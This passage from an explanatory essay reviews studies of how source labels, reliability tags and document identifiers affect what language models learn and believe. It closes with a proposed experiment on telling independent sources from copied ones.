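Source labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages so that they would know exactly what the labels meant. They built sentences in five steps, with two possible sets of rules at each step, which gives 2⁵ = 32 grammars. Each label identified the rules for one step. Half of the training sentences had labels, and the other half had blanks instead.

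The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a sentence without labels and checked how often they completed it grammatically.

| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Three labels | All five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

When prompts had only five symbols, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. A test of their activations found little information about which grammar the prompt came from. The labels had supplied this information during training, and the models had not learned to infer it from a few symbols. With longer prompts, they caught up with the models trained without labels, and those trained with three labels did slightly better.

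Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. For a prompt x, a continuation y and a label j,

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, j) × P(j | x),

where the sum runs over all possible labels. The calculation for the Great Wall has the same form, with the kind of site as the label. Training with labels makes it easier to learn what each source would say, P(y | x, j), but harder to learn which source fits the prompt, P(j | x).

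A short question such as "Can you see the Great Wall from the Moon?" gives little sign of what kind of source should answer it. If the result extends to ordinary language, metadata conditioning could be least helpful for the kind of question people ask about misconceptions. Gao and colleagues' main tests would have hidden this weakness because their five worked examples made the prompts longer. But artificial grammars are much simpler than language, and Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled text throughout training instead of ending with a cooldown.

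### Learning which sources to believe

Earlier experiments tested more directly whether a model can learn that one source is more reliable than another. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements about which alias belonged to which person. Each statement began with one of two random tags, which stood for two sources.

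The researchers also trained the model on questions and answers that used the aliases. If "xyz" was Cleopatra in a statement with the reliable tag, the answers described xyz as a queen. If "abc" was Socrates in a statement with the unreliable tag, the answers might place abc in modern Britain. The model could therefore learn from the answers how much to rely on each tag.

Next, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, without questions or answers. The model's answers to questions about these aliases were more consistent with the statements that carried the reliable tag. It had predicted the wording of both kinds of statement equally well, so the difference lay in how it used them. The effect was small. It appeared in models with at least a billion parameters and grew with model size.

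One explanation is that training changes the model differently for each tag. The researchers compared how learning a statement would change the model's parameters with how learning the matching answers would change them. The two changes were more alike when the statement had the reliable tag, even if the model had not yet seen that statement. Learning such a statement would therefore also move the model towards the matching answers. It is still unclear why training produces this pattern.

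When both tags were right only half the time, the model correctly ignored them. But when the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model took up the rare false statements with that tag more than the true statements with the unreliable tag. A model that behaved like this on real text would repeat a respected encyclopaedia's mistake even if a less reliable site had corrected it.

In another test, the model had to name the person behind an alias. It did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain. This result suggests that the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one.

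At about the same time, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied how labels affect what a model memorises. Gao and colleagues report that the models were trained on invented biographies mixed with unrelated text, and remembered the biographies better when a special marker preceded them. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that a website's address could help a model to recognise good sources in the same way. Their argument partly anticipated metadata conditioning, but their experiment used only two kinds of synthetic text and no real addresses.

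Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a source's usefulness in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment depended on how many documents covered a subject, whereas in their own it depended on whether the source agreed with other data. Coverage can't protect a model from a popular myth, because many documents cover the myth, and agreement can't either if most of the other data repeat it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could appear consistently supported and so mislead a model about its sources. The experiment with invented newspapers in *Formality is Favored* shows how easily this could happen, since nine rewordings of one record taught a model which newspapers to favour.

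### Keeping track of where a claim came from

A model could notice later that two claims share an origin only if it retained some link between each claim and its source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for such a link by training a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal numbers which tag had introduced an alias. The classifier failed when the tag came at the start of each statement, as in their main experiments, but succeeded when the tag came after the alias. The model may therefore have absorbed claims at different strengths without keeping a usable record of who made them, though a failed classifier doesn't prove that the information is missing.

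Metadata conditioning also puts the source before the text. If it has the same effect on a larger scale, the model could learn that a site is unreliable and believe its claims less, but be unable to reconsider those claims after someone discovers that the site had copied them.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to preserve this link by giving each document an identifier and training a model to cite it. They generated 100,000 short documents from facts about fictitious people. They first trained the model on the documents with their identifiers, placed at the beginning, at the end or after every sentence. They then trained it to answer questions and cite the right identifier for some of the documents, and tested it on the others.

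The model became reasonably good at citing documents it had not practised on, and it lost little of its ability to predict text. This depended on showing it each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. The researchers also had to stop it from reading neighbouring documents in the same stretch of training text, because it otherwise linked facts to the wrong identifiers.

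If such a model could list all the documents behind an answer, a person or another program could check whether they shared an origin. However, each fact in the experiment appeared in only one document, and Khalifa and colleagues left citation of several documents to future work. A popular myth may appear in thousands of documents. Citing one of them would usefully show the reader where the myth appears, but not how many people had checked it.

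### Reliability and independence

The experiments with tags and addresses teach a model at most how reliable each site is. Independence is a relationship between sources, so a model that has learned only how often each site is right can't distinguish three separate confirmations from one report and two copies of it.

Ordinary training might still teach a model that one site copies another, because that pattern helps it predict the second site's text once it has learned a mistake from the first. This makes the model better at reproducing the copy, but it doesn't train the model to discount the copied claim when it answers a question.

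Such a reason could come from text that independently shows what is true, as the answers did in the tag experiment. If two tags always made the same mistakes, a model could predict those answers better by counting the pair as one source. Researchers could test this by extending the experiment of Krasheninnikov and colleagues to four tags, each right 70% of the time. Two would always make the same mistakes, and the other two would make mistakes independently. Training would include enough questions and answers for the model to learn both patterns.

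The model would then read statements about new aliases, each with two possible identities. The dependent pair would support one identity and the independent pair the other, in the same number of documents and with the same wording. By Bayes' rule, the identity supported by the independent pair should have a probability of 0.70, because only the independent pair's second statement adds evidence. A model that had learned only how often each tag is right would give each identity a probability of 0.50.

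This test would need only a small model and a few thousand aliases. But it would be easier than the real task, because the tags would be visible and each pair would always behave the same way. On the web, a newspaper may investigate one story and copy the next from an agency, so a model would have to judge dependence separately for each claim.
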